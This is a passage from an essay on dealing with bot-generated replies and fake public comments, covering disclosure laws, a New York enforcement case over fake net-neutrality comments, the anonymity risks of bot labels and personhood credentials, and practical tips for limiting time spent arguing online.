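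The California law has produced few if any public cases, and the European duties are only four months old. Laws against impersonation have a better record. New York's attorney general obtained more than $4 million from three companies that supplied millions of fake comments to the net neutrality consultation. The companies had used real people's names, so investigators could ask those people whether they had agreed, which would be impossible with invented people.

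Disclosure laws will probably restrain businesses that have an address and a reputation, such as advocacy firms and sellers of reply software. These laws can do little about someone who runs a free model from another country under a false name, who is also the person most likely to run a covert bot.

Stricter enforcement of bot labels would threaten anonymous speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required names on campaign leaflets, in the case of a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label reveals much less than a name, but Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warn in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcing it could still unmask people, because an anonymous critic whom the authorities suspect of being a bot may have to come forward to prove otherwise. People often call human opponents bots, so officials would receive many false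 complaints, some from opponents trying to find out who a critic is.

A personhood credential could settle such a complaint without revealing anyone's name. A law requiring everyone to have one would be more dangerous, because whoever issued the credentials could then decide who was allowed to speak. Governments could more safely make credentials available and let each forum decide whether to ask for them.

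### What individuals can do

On several platforms, including X and Bluesky, the author of a post can already restrict replies to accounts they follow or mention. This stops strangers' bots almost completely and is much harder to get around than any fee discussed above, because the author chooses which accounts can reply. But it also shuts out honest critics and newcomers. A sensible compromise is to leave replies open at first and restrict them once many of the people replying aren't reading the answers.

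Someone who wants to keep replies open can answer once, for the people reading along. The answer can name the trick or the main error, link to the evidence and say that no further replies will follow, so onlookers know that later silence isn't a concession. This takes 12 minutes, however many replies arrive afterwards. If someone raises a good new objection, the writer can add it to the original answer, where people will see it.

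It helps to decide on a limit before starting, because after an hour of arguing, each further reply seems like little extra effort. The limit also removes the need to work out whether the opponent is a machine, since a person who repeats the same point for the sixth time deserves no more time than a program does. This avoids the risk of insulting a person by calling them a bot.

People find it harder to stop arguing if they think the other side will then win. They can share the replies with allies, each taking one evening a week, so the work doesn't all fall on whoever cares most. They can also take the argument to the people who will decide it. A resident who objects to a building project needs to convince the planning committee, and an hour spent on one clear letter to its members will probably do more than an hour answering ten strangers under a post.
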